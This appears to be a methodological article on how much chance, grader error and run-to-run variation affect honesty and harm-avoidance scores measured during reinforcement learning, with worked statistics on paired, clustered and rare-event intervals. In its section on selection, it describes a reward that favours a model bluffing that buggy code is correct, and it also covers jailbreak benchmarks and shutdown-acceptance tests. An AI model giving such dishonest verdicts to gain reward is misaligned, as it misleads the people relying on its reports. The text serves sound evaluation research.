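# Seed and run-to-run variance in measurements of honesty and harm-avoidance during reinforcement learning

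## What is measured and what can make it vary

Researchers test language models for honesty and harm-avoidance, and many repeat the tests during training to see whether it is making the model better or worse behaved. Suppose a model answers honestly on 92% of the test questions at one point in training and 88% at a later point. Training may have made the model less honest. But the model may also have answered a few questions differently by chance, the grader may have made different mistakes the second time, or the drop may be particular to this training run and not appear in another run with the same settings. On a test of 200 questions with one answer each, the drop is eight answers, and its standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would take with unlimited data) is about three percentage points.

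### How reinforcement learning trains a model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software draws one token using those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts them using answers the model itself writes.

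A widely used method is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for an open-source version of it, breaks the procedure into steps. The software takes a batch of prompts and has the model write several answers to each. A reward function, which may be a program that checks the answer or another model that rates it, gives every answer a number. The software then works out each answer's advantage:

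advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of its group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, it adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Some versions leave out the division.

If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right and earn 1, and the other six are wrong and earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. Before the division, each right answer therefore has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight were right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a right answer overstates how sure the model is, the update reinforces the overstatement along with the mathematics.

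The recipe is everything the researchers fix by design: the starting model, the data, the reward and the settings. A run is one execution of the recipe from start to end, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one step of a run. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to click on the right part of a computer screen and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps over 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint is a complete model that researchers can test by itself. A graph of "honesty during training" plots the test results from successive checkpoints and connects them with a line.

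### How a disposition score comes about

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendency to behave in a particular way, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. A disposition score measures one such tendency as the share of test questions or scenarios on which the model behaves honestly or avoids harm.

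For example, Kaplan's test of whether a model accepts human oversight has 30 questions, each about a situation in which the model might have to accept being stopped or modified. Another model rewrites each question in six wordings, which makes 180 prompts. The model under test answers them at a temperature of 0.7, so the choice of each token is partly random. A judge model from a different family then classifies each reply as acceptance, conditional acceptance, or refusal. Only plain acceptance counts as aligned, and the score is the share of replies in that category. Counting conditional acceptance as well would give a higher score for the same replies. A disposition score therefore depends partly on what its designer counts as aligned, and two checkpoints are comparable only if they are scored by the same definition.

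Some tests need no judge. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show a model short Python functions, half of them with a planted bug, and ask it to call each one correct or buggy. They measure honesty as the share of buggy functions that the model calls buggy. They know the right verdicts because they planted the bugs, and they always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), so they add no deliberate randomness when generating answers. The measure is narrow, however. A model that called every function buggy would score 100%, so Bottman and Oblomkov also report how often the model calls correct functions correct.

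### What a seed controls, and what it leaves open

Computers generate "random" numbers with a fixed rule that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. A reinforcement learning run can use this sequence in several places.

- **Initial values of added weights.** Many researchers leave the original weights alone and train a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA, and some of the added weights start at random values. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) the seed sets these values as well as the order of the data. Bottman and Oblomkov train all the original weights instead, so their repeated runs can begin from identical numbers.
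- **Prompts and their order.** In *WinDOM* the seed picks 8,000 training prompts out of a larger collection and then shuffles them.
- **Sampling of the training answers.** The same seed governs the draws by which the model writes its answers during training. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has nothing like this, because there the answers already stand in the dataset.

A seed controls different things in different papers. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of seed. The pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, while the seed for later training (supervised and preference training, without reinforcement learning) sets only the order of the examples. Two figures for "variation between seeds" are comparable only if the seeds controlled the same things.

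Two runs can differ even when a seed controls every random draw, because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) returns 0.1. A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. The same prompt can therefore produce very slightly different probabilities. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

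Training adds more sources of this kind. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual of a common machine-learning library, warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software releases or types of hardware. Several of the library's fast routines for computing weight updates are nondeterministic by default, and the deterministic alternatives are often slower. Reinforcement learning also often uses one program to write the answers and another to adjust the weights. The two should compute the same probabilities, but Hugging Face notes that they differ slightly in practice, so the answers come from a model slightly different from the one being trained.

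According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), seeding controls the randomness of sampling, but preventing numerical differences requires deterministic routines and servers whose output for one request does not depend on the others. Researchers can measure the effect of these numerical differences by running the same recipe twice with the same seed, which Chang and colleagues call a same-seed rerun. Any difference between the two models must then come from hardware and software.

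### Why small accidents can grow

In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own samples, so a random difference between runs at step 10 changes the weights, which changes the answers the model generates at step 11 and then trains on. Supervised fine-tuning does not have this feedback, because its dataset stays the same whatever happens in the early steps.

Suppose that a model admits ignorance in one of every ten answers to a hard question, guesses wrongly in the rest, and is rewarded only for the admissions. The chance that a group of eight answers contains no admission is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If this happens in one run, all eight rewards are equal and the group gives no training signal about admitting ignorance. In a second run with another seed, one of the eight answers admits ignorance and gets a large positive advantage. If the update raises the rate of admissions to 15%, the chance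 that the next such group contains none falls to 27%. If updates on other prompts meanwhile lower the rate in the first run to 5%, the chance there rises to 66%. The two runs have the same recipe, but the gap between them now tends to widen, because the run with fewer admissions is less likely to sample one and reinforce it.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) derives a related tendency from the update rule of REINFORCE, a simpler method from the same family. Tokens that are already probable receive proportionally larger updates than improbable ones, and probability gradually concentrates on the answer that was initially most probable.

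Early differences between runs need not grow. A run contains thousands of groups, and chance effects in different groups partly cancel. A reward that consistently favours honesty can also pull runs with different early histories towards the same behaviour. Differences are presumably more likely to grow where the reward does not depend on honesty. For example, if a program checks only the final number in a mathematics problem, the reward does not correct chance changes in how candid the rest of the answer is.

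### The layers of variation

A single disposition score is the end of a chain, and chance can enter at each link.

| Layer | What varies | How to see the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answer | One model answers one question differently on different occasions | Ask the same question again |
| Question | The model is honest on some questions and not on others, and a test contains only some of the possible questions | Write new questions of the same kind |
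| Judge | Borderline answers get different labels, and some kinds of answer get the wrong label every time | Label the same answers again, or use a second judge |
| Checkpoint | The model itself moves up and down from step to step | Test neighbouring checkpoints |
| Run | Two executions of one recipe end in different models | Train again with a new seed |
| Recipe | Different starting models, data, rewards or settings have different effects | Change the recipe and compare several runs of each version |

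Evaluation noise is variation in a score when the model has not changed. It comes from the sampled answers, the questions and the judges. The model itself can also vary between checkpoints and between runs. Run-to-run variance means differences in true disposition between runs of one recipe. A model's true disposition is the score it would get with unlimited questions and answers and a faultless judge.

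Reducing variance in one layer does little to reduce it in the others. Testing a checkpoint on ten thousand questions can measure it precisely, but doesn't show how a second run would have scored. Ten runs tested on twenty questions each sample the training recipe fairly well, but each score is imprecise. The layers also affect a comparison between checkpoints differently from a single score. If both checkpoints answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores but doesn't necessarily create a gap between them. The same is true of an overly strict judge, provided it is equally strict with both checkpoints. Training can break that condition by changing the style of the answers, for example by making them longer or more hedged, so that the judge makes different errors.

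### Three claims in one number

Someone who reports the fall from 92% to 88% may mean that this checkpoint scores lower, that this run changed the model, or that this training recipe changes models. These claims are easy to confuse but need quite different evidence.

Comparing two checkpoints' scores is enough to show that one scored lower on the test. To claim that the run changed the model, the researcher has to rule out evaluation noise, because this claim means that the true disposition differs between the two checkpoints. A claim about the recipe also covers runs that nobody has carried out. It needs several independent runs, because one run is a single instance of what the recipe can produce, however many questions the test contains.

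Published work often treats a result from one checkpoint as a result about the training recipe. Chang and colleagues criticize benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, because the benchmarks test one checkpoint but researchers treat the result as a property of the data and safety training behind it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports the same habit in its own project. Every claim there had been that recipe B was worse than recipe A because A scored x and B scored y. That inference assumes that a second run of recipe A would score x again, which no one on the project had checked. The paper compares this check to measuring one object twice with a ruler before declaring that two objects differ in length.

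Sometimes a claim about a single model is the one that matters. A company deciding whether to release the 88% checkpoint needs to know about that model, because its customers will use it, whether or not another seed would have turned out better. But a researcher who writes that reinforcement learning on mathematics makes models less honest is making a claim about a recipe, and probably about a whole family of recipes.

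### Selection, decay and drift

Showing that a change is real does not establish its cause. Selection is a change in a disposition that happens because the change increases reward. Decay is a loss in a consistent direction that does not increase reward. Drift is undirected change that varies in sign and size from run to run.

Bottman and Oblomkov's Python task shows how a reward can select for dishonesty. Tests can prove that a function is buggy but not that it is correct, so the verdict "correct" always earns a reward, b, without being checked. On a buggy function, that verdict is a bluff. The honest verdict must include an input meant to make the function fail, and it earns a reward, r, only if the function does fail on it, which happens with probability p. On buggy functions alone, the reward favours bluffing whenever p × r < b. For example, if both rewards are 1 and p is 70%, honesty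 earns 0.7 on average and bluffing earns 1.

It would be decay if a model trained only on mathematics became somewhat more willing to comply with harmful requests in every run, even though no reward depended on such requests. If the same training made the model more willing to comply in some runs and more cautious in others, with no overall tendency either way, that would be drift. Kaplan uses "drift" more broadly, for any change in disposition, so a result that Kaplan's paper calls drift could be any of the three.

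Decay and drift differ only in whether repeated runs move the same way. A single run that falls from 92% to 88% is not enough to distinguish them, even if the fall is certainly real.

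## Noise in the evaluation when the model has not changed

A score can fall from 92% to 88% even when the model has not changed, in which case there is no decay or drift to explain. If researchers tested the 92% checkpoint on another 200 questions of the same kind, a score of 90% or 94% would not be surprising. They know much more about this noise than about differences between training runs, because they can measure it on a finished model without any further training.

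### Sampled answers and sampled questions

Even with a faultless judge, a score contains answer-sampling noise, from the draws by which the model writes its answers, and question-sampling noise, from the choice of questions for the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two prediction noise and data noise, and adds them with the law of total variance:

total variance = variance of the honesty rate between questions + average variance of the answers within a question

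A question's honesty rate is the share of honest answers the model would give if it were asked that question endlessly. Suppose the rate is 100% on half the questions and 84% on the other half, for an average of 92%. Every rate is 8 points from the average, so the variance between questions is 0.08², or 0.0064. Answers to a question with honesty rate p have variance p(1 − p), which is zero for the first half and 0.1344 for the second, or 0.0672 on average. The between-question variance and this average add up to a total variance of 0.0736.

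The same total comes out of 0.92 × 0.08, and this is no accident. With one answer per question, the total depends only on the average score. A model that is always honest on 92% of questions and never on the rest also has a total variance of 0.0736, but there all of it comes from the questions. The split matters because asking again reduces only the answer noise. With K answers to each of n questions,

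variance of the score = (variance between questions + answer variance / K) / n

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling six cuts it by five ninths, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. In the example with rates of 100% and 84%, answer noise makes up 91% of the variance, so repeated answers would help far more.

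Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove answer noise, even though it may take less compute, because it changes what the test measures. Suppose a model gives a one-word verdict and picks the honest word 60% of the time on every question. At temperature 0 the software always takes the more probable word, so the model scores 100%. This removes the noise, but it also hides the dishonesty that users would encounter at an ordinary temperature. Bottman and Oblomkov's greedy scores have the same limit because they show only which verdict the model favours, so a model that bluffs 40% of the time could look perfectly honest.

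Question noise is easy to overlook in a graph of scores during training because every checkpoint answers the same questions. As Wang points out, the wobble of the line therefore reflects only the other kind of noise. Question noise doesn't matter to someone who cares only about those particular questions, but it does matter for a claim about honesty in general, because a different set of questions might have given a different gap between the same two checkpoints.

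### The fall from 92% to 88%

For a score p on n independent questions with one answer each, the plain standard error is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 200 questions, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points at a score of 92% and 2.3 points at 88%. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squares, which is 3.0 points. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. The four-point fall is 1.3 standard errors, so it is not significant, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 1.9. Two equally honest models would differ significantly by chance in about one comparison in twenty, so a researcher who compares many checkpoints is more likely to find at least one such difference.

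That calculation throws away information if both checkpoints answered the same questions. A paired comparison takes the difference on each question (1 if the answer turned dishonest, −1 if it turned honest, 0 if it stayed the same) and computes the standard error from those differences:

paired standard error = √( variance of the differences / n )

Suppose 14 of the 200 answers changed from honest to dishonest and 6 changed from dishonest to honest. The net loss is still eight honest answers, but the standard error is now 2.2 points. The fall is 1.8 standard errors, which is closer to the threshold but still below it. If each of the 20 changed answers had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time.

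The two scores alone don't fix the paired standard error. All three rows below describe a fall from 92% to 88%.

| Turned dishonest | Turned honest | Standard error of the fall | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1.4 points | 2.9 |
| 14 | 6 | 2.2 points | 1.8 |
| 22 | 14 | 3.0 points | 1.3 |

The last row is roughly what we would see if the two checkpoints' answers were independent, in which case pairing does not make the comparison more precise. Researchers who publish only two percentages therefore leave out how many answers changed in each direction, which is the number a reader most needs.

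### When pairing helps

Miller's formula for the gain is short:

paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 × covariance of the two models' success rates / n

The covariance is large when both models do badly on the same questions, so the effect of question difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Pairing can't remove answer noise, because each model's answers vary independently of the other's. If a model had the same 92% chance of answering honestly on every question, pairing would not reduce the variance, because there would be no differences in difficulty to cancel.

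Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are closely related models, so the questions that are hard for one are probably mostly hard for the other. Pairing should then leave mostly answer noise, which repeated answers can reduce. Wang gives figures for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. An unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance, a paired comparison needs 8, and a paired comparison with many answers per problem needs between 2 and 4.

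Wang also compared two models trained from the same starting checkpoint on 500 software-repair tasks. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. Pairing the results by task raised the difference to 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Averaging makes good use of data that training produces anyway, but it compares two stretches of training instead of two single checkpoints.

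From more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, Wang derives the rule of thumb that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error is usually about as large as the plain standard error of one model. The worked example fits, with a paired standard error of 2.2 points against 1.9 and 2.3 for the individual models. But all of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers. Answer noise may not also outweigh question noise on tests of honesty, where a model may be consistently honest about some subjects and evasive about others.

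### Why paraphrases belong together

The formulas so far assume that each prompt adds independent information, but paraphrases of the same question don't. A model that accepts shutdown in one described situation will probably accept it when the description is reworded. Kaplan's oversight test has 180 prompts, made up of 30 questions in six wordings each. At a score of 90%, the plain formula with n = 180 gives a standard error of 2.2 points. If all six wordings of a question always got the same label, the test would effectively have 30 observations, and the standard error would be 5.5 points.

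Most tests lie somewhere between those extremes, and Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which finds the right place from the data:

clustered standard error = √( plain standard error² + S / n² )

S is the sum of the products of two prompts' deviations from the average score, taken over every pair of different prompts within a family and counting each pair in both orders. If wordings of one question tend to succeed and fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they behave independently, S is near zero and the standard error is close to the plain formula's result.

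Miller computed standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on ability tests. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages, so it is a fair stand-in for a test built from paraphrases. Clustering raised its standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error roughly tripled. Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster, so ten answers to each of 200 questions are not 2,000 independent observations. A researcher comparing two checkpoints should cluster the question-by-question differences in the same way.

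A simpler approximation appears in Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. With m prompts per family and a correlation ρ between prompts in the same family,

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 180 prompts in families of six, a correlation of 0.5 would leave an effective 51.

### How often refusals flip

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured answer-sampling noise in harm-avoidance using four finished chat models with 7 to 12 billion weights, without training them further. Each model answered 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. A request flipped at a given temperature if a model's five answers to it didn't all get the same label.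 Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

Rounding differences in the hardware probably account for many of the flips at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text with all five seeds for 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. The judge caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0. Qwen gave five identical answers to 154 requests, and the judge labelled nine of those sets inconsistently.

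Larsen also used a different judge to check how well a single answer represents Llama's behavior. The label of one answer matched the majority label of five on 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and on 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the majority includes the answer being tested. A model that refuses a request once may also comply on another attempt. Among the 454 combinations of model and request that produced any compliance, Larsen puts the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance at two.

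Larsen concludes that evaluators with different seeds could reach contradictory verdicts on the same model. This applies much more to individual requests than to an average over many. Suppose 19.4% of the requests were coin tosses and the model's behaviour on the rest were fixed. The score on 876 requests would then have a standard deviation of only 0.7 points between repeats, because most flips cancel. On 200 requests it would be 1.6 points, which matters when the change being measured is four points.

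Flip rates also depend on how many times the model is asked each request. A model that complies with a request 5% of the time has a 23% chance of flipping in five answers and a 64% chance in twenty, so flip rates from studies with different numbers of seeds aren't comparable. Flip rates also depend on how answers are labeled. Across all 20 settings, 24.9% of requests flipped, but this fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal.

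The flips were concentrated in requests where it is debatable whether complying does harm. Of the 112 requests that Larsen's keyword search classed as copyright-related, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of Llama's 20 answers shared a label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. A test full of borderline cases will be noisier than an equally long test of flagrant ones, but it may also be more useful, since training presumably changes a model's borderline conduct first.

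### Noise that more questions do not remove

Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers of two of the models. It classed 87% of 35,005 answers as refusals, while Claude 3.5 Haiku classed 80% of the same answers as refusals. Changing the judge therefore moved the refusal rate by almost seven points, more than the fall from 92% to 88%, and another 35,000 answers would not have narrowed the gap. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) similarly reports that a judge model agreed with itself 86% of the time at temperature 1.0, while different judge models agreed with each other 76% of the time. Repeating the labels averages out a judge's inconsistency but does not remove systematic differences between judges.

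Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measures how much each choice in an evaluation contributes. In simplified form, with N questions, M judges and V wordings of the instructions,

variance of the score = question variance / N + judge variance / M + wording variance / V + joint terms

Increasing N shrinks the first term and some of the joint ones. The judge term stays as it is until the researcher adds judges.

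Messing applied the full version to 141 answers from four models to prompts in AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judge models decided whether each answer was safe. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and 12.4% from rewordings that affected the judges differently. Differences between items within a hazard category contributed 20.8%. Wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, and temperature alone had a negligible effect. Three judges are a small sample for estimating how much judges vary, and 94% of the labels were "safe", so the exact shares may not carry over to other tests. When Messing left out any one judge, the order of importance held and the judge-related terms still made up at least 68% of the variance.

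Ignoring these terms can make confidence intervals less reliable as data is added. Messing shows this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Messing took the average over three judges and five wordings as the true value, then computed ordinary intervals from one judge and one wording. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time. The extra data had narrowed the interval around one judge's average, which was slightly off. These were judgements of quality, not ethics, but the arithmetic is the same.

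On the safety items, Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost of using one of each. Using five wordings and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

The largest term in Messing's decomposition matters least when comparing checkpoints, though, because the judge's strictness cancels out if it stays constant. The remaining risk is that a change in the style of the answers changes the judge's errors, which the decomposition doesn't account for. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that safety judges often changed their verdict when the same response was paraphrased or translated. A null test can't detect this problem because it compares a model with itself, so the style is the same both times. Better checks are to have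 a second judge from another model family label both checkpoints' answers, and to have people read the answers whose labels changed.

Hardware and software can shift scores too. The evidence here comes from mathematics tests, so it concerns ability rather than honesty or harm-avoidance. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the largest spreads on tests of 30 and 40 problems. Fifteen points seems too high for a standard deviation, because independent answers to 30 problems can't produce one above about 9 points, and the largest value in their main results is also about 9. Even with a standard deviation of 9 points, a single pass over 30 problems can easily give a misleading score.

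The same team ran identical models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on the 30-problem test, even after averaging over seeds. Some of that is probably remaining seed noise, since an average of ten scores still has a standard error of around two points. But scoring every checkpoint on the same machines with the same software takes little extra effort, and a researcher who scores early checkpoints on one cluster and late ones on another can't tell whether a change in scores comes from the hardware or from training.

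### Behaviour that is rare

Many of the behaviours that matter most, such as helping with a weapon or sabotaging a task, should almost never happen. The usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors works badly for such rare events. If a model behaves dishonestly on 2 of 200 questions, the interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, which includes impossible negative rates. If it behaves dishonestly on none, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 200 questions can't rule out a low rate of dishonesty.

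Confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem can be unreliable because they assume that scores scatter around the true rate in a symmetrical bell curve. This is nearly true for large samples when the rate is in the middle of the range, but false near the ends. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with true rates drawn evenly from the whole range. Nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests had even lower coverage. Clustered standard errors are also unreliable when the sample is small, so results from a test with 30 families of paraphrases need some caution even after correcting for clustering.

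For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The first, the Wilson interval, contains every candidate rate under which the observed count would be unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from that candidate rate instead of the observed one. For 2 dishonest answers in 200, it runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. The second is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. An older method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees at least the stated coverage but tends to be wider than necessary. Free software can calculate all three in a line or two of code.

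When a behaviour never occurs in n independent trials, one can still put a ceiling on its rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers know this as the rule of three. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it and warns that a trial with no adverse events does not show that the drug never causes them. Zero cases in 200 questions is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%. Kaur gives upper limits of 0.57% for 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench) and 0.14% for 2,100. The lower limit is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so the model may never behave that way.

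A clean result is stronger evidence against high rates of harm than against low ones. A model that does harm on 1% of prompts would have a 0.5% chance of passing all 520. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 59%, and it would take about 3,000 prompts to bring it below 5%. The evidence is weaker still when prompts are paraphrases of each other. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as only about 150 independent ones under Kaur's approximation, which raises the ceiling on the harm rate from 0.57% to roughly 2%. The ceiling also applies only to prompts like those in the test.

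It also matters whether n counts questions or answers. Kaur's example is the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports a harmful result on 4 of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled for each. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.3% and 3.1%. But users receive single answers, and Anthropic did not publish enough to calculate what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

The same scarcity affects comparisons between checkpoints. Suppose the early checkpoint gives no dishonest answers in 200 and the later one gives three. If the two were equally honest, three dishonest answers would all come from the same checkpoint one time in four. With none from the early checkpoint, the later one would have to give at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

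## The smallest change an evaluation can detect

Researchers who want to test checkpoints during training have to choose the number of questions before they see any scores, and the right number depends on how small a change they want to detect. Kaplan works this out by calibrating a disposition test the way a laboratory calibrates a scale, which involves weighing the same object twice, weighing something known, and stating the smallest difference the scale can resolve. All the training in the study is supervised fine-tuning on ready-made answers, so its figures for measurement noise should carry over to reinforcement learning better than its figures for how much the models changed.

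### Known doses of harmful advice

Kaplan tested two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answers directly. The first of three question batteries is the oversight test described earlier, with 30 questions in six wordings each. The second, a self-interest battery of the same size, tests whether the model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task does not need. Hedged replies do not count as aligned in this battery. The third has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, each in a single wording.

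To produce changes in the models, Kaplan fine-tuned them on answers to 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers, or dose, ranged from 0 to 100%, and the rest were correct. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same. Kaplan compares each fine-tuned model with the 0% version instead of the original model, because training on correct advice also has side effects. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after training on only correct medical advice. If Kaplan had used the original model as the baseline, that drop would have been counted as an effect of the harmful answers.

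With reasoning on, the fully harmful dataset lowered Qwen's self-interest score from 96.6% to 84.5%, a fall of 12 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 17). This result serves as a positive control, which checks that a test detects a change where researchers have good reason to expect one. Without a positive control, researchers could mistake a test that always returns the same score for a stable measurement.

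The comparison with a scale is imperfect because a brass weight has a known mass, but the effect of a dose of bad advice is unknown even when its composition is known. Kaplan's earlier *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) used as positive controls two ways of speeding up a model that had previously lowered its score by 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point quality scale. In the new test they lowered it by 1.07 and 1.67 points. The second method again lowered quality more, but both losses were much larger than before, which Kaplan attributes to random sampling of answers and a harder set of problems.

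Simulation avoids this difficulty because the researcher chooses the size of the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes simulating each main statistic before testing any model, once with no effect and once with a planted effect. For a disposition score, one could randomly relabel 4% of a checkpoint's stored answers from honest to dishonest and count how often the analysis detects the drop. This tests the statistical analysis, but not whether the questions and the judge would pick up a real change in behaviour.

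### A comparison whose true result is zero

In Kaplan's null test, a model answers every prompt twice, and the analysis treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, even if the judge is biased, because the two sets are interchangeable. Kaplan ran this test on 40 combinations of model and settings. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 on self-interest, which is the number expected by chance, in 1 on oversight, and in none on harmful requests. The measured difference on self-interest was typically about 3 points, even though the true difference was zero.

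A single comparison on a small test can easily mislead. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own filtered answers to mathematics problems and checked whether it still refused harmful requests. On a probe of ten requests, refusals fell by 10 points. They then used 50 requests and measured the change between the same stored checkpoints three times, without retraining. For one version of the training, refusals fell by 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. The 11.5-point fall was statistically significant, so a team that had run only that test could have reported that self-training erodes safety.

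The null is an estimate, so it helps to measure it more than once. Xu and colleagues retested an untrained model on a mathematics test, which measures ability rather than honesty or harm-avoidance, and counted how many previously unsolved problems it seemed to start solving. The rate was 0 of 25 in one comparison, but 5.8% across 110 comparisons. It took nine separate evaluations of the untrained model before the estimate stayed within two percentage points of the final figure.

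A null test run on a single server also misses differences between servers. Kaplan found that readings of the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. One 2.8-point gap shrank to 0.3 when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, so the servers may not be the whole cause. But 3 points is about the smallest change that Kaplan's most precise battery can detect. Kaplan retested the starting model in every session, which at least makes such shifts visible.

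### Noise from the judge and from the model

Kaplan had the judge label the same replies twice to separate the judge's inconsistency from the randomness of the models' answers. In six comparisons on self-interest, the judge accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability and the models' randomness for 73 to 96%. The remainder came from differences between the models that varied from question to question. The judge gave the same label both times on 98.5% of 600 replies, so a more consistent judge would have improved precision very little, and adding questions would have improved it much more.

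Messing found that judges contribute most of the variance on safety items, but that study compared several judges and decomposed score levels, whereas Kaplan used one judge and decomposed the difference between two models. Kaplan's 2 to 16% also covers only the judge's inconsistency, because relabelling doesn't detect mistakes the judge makes consistently. Kaplan's judge tended to make one such mistake, assigning a category even to replies based on a misreading of the question. Excluding replies without a position removed 24 to 30% of the paired replies for Llama. The large effects remained, but three marginal ones were no longer significant.

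### From standard error to minimum detectable change

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a test would find statistically significant with a stated probability, usually 80%. That probability is the test's power. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains where the usual multiplier comes from. If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, half of all estimates would fall short of it. For 80% of them to clear it, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors away:

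minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

For 90% power the multiplier is about 3.2, and for 95% it is about 3.6.

In the earlier example of 200 questions, where 14 answers turned dishonest and 6 turned honest, the paired standard error was 2.2 points, so the minimum detectable change is 6.2 points. A true fall of four points would reach significance only about 44% of the time, so a researcher who cares about falls of that size needs a larger test. If answers keep changing at the same rate, about 480 questions would give 80% power. Detecting a true fall of two points with the same power would take about 1,950 questions. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable change takes about four times as many.

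An estimate can be significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable change. In this example, the minimum detectable change is 6.2 points, but any estimate above 4.3 points would be significant. The minimum detectable change is how large a true change must be for the test to detect it reliably, not a threshold for judging the result.

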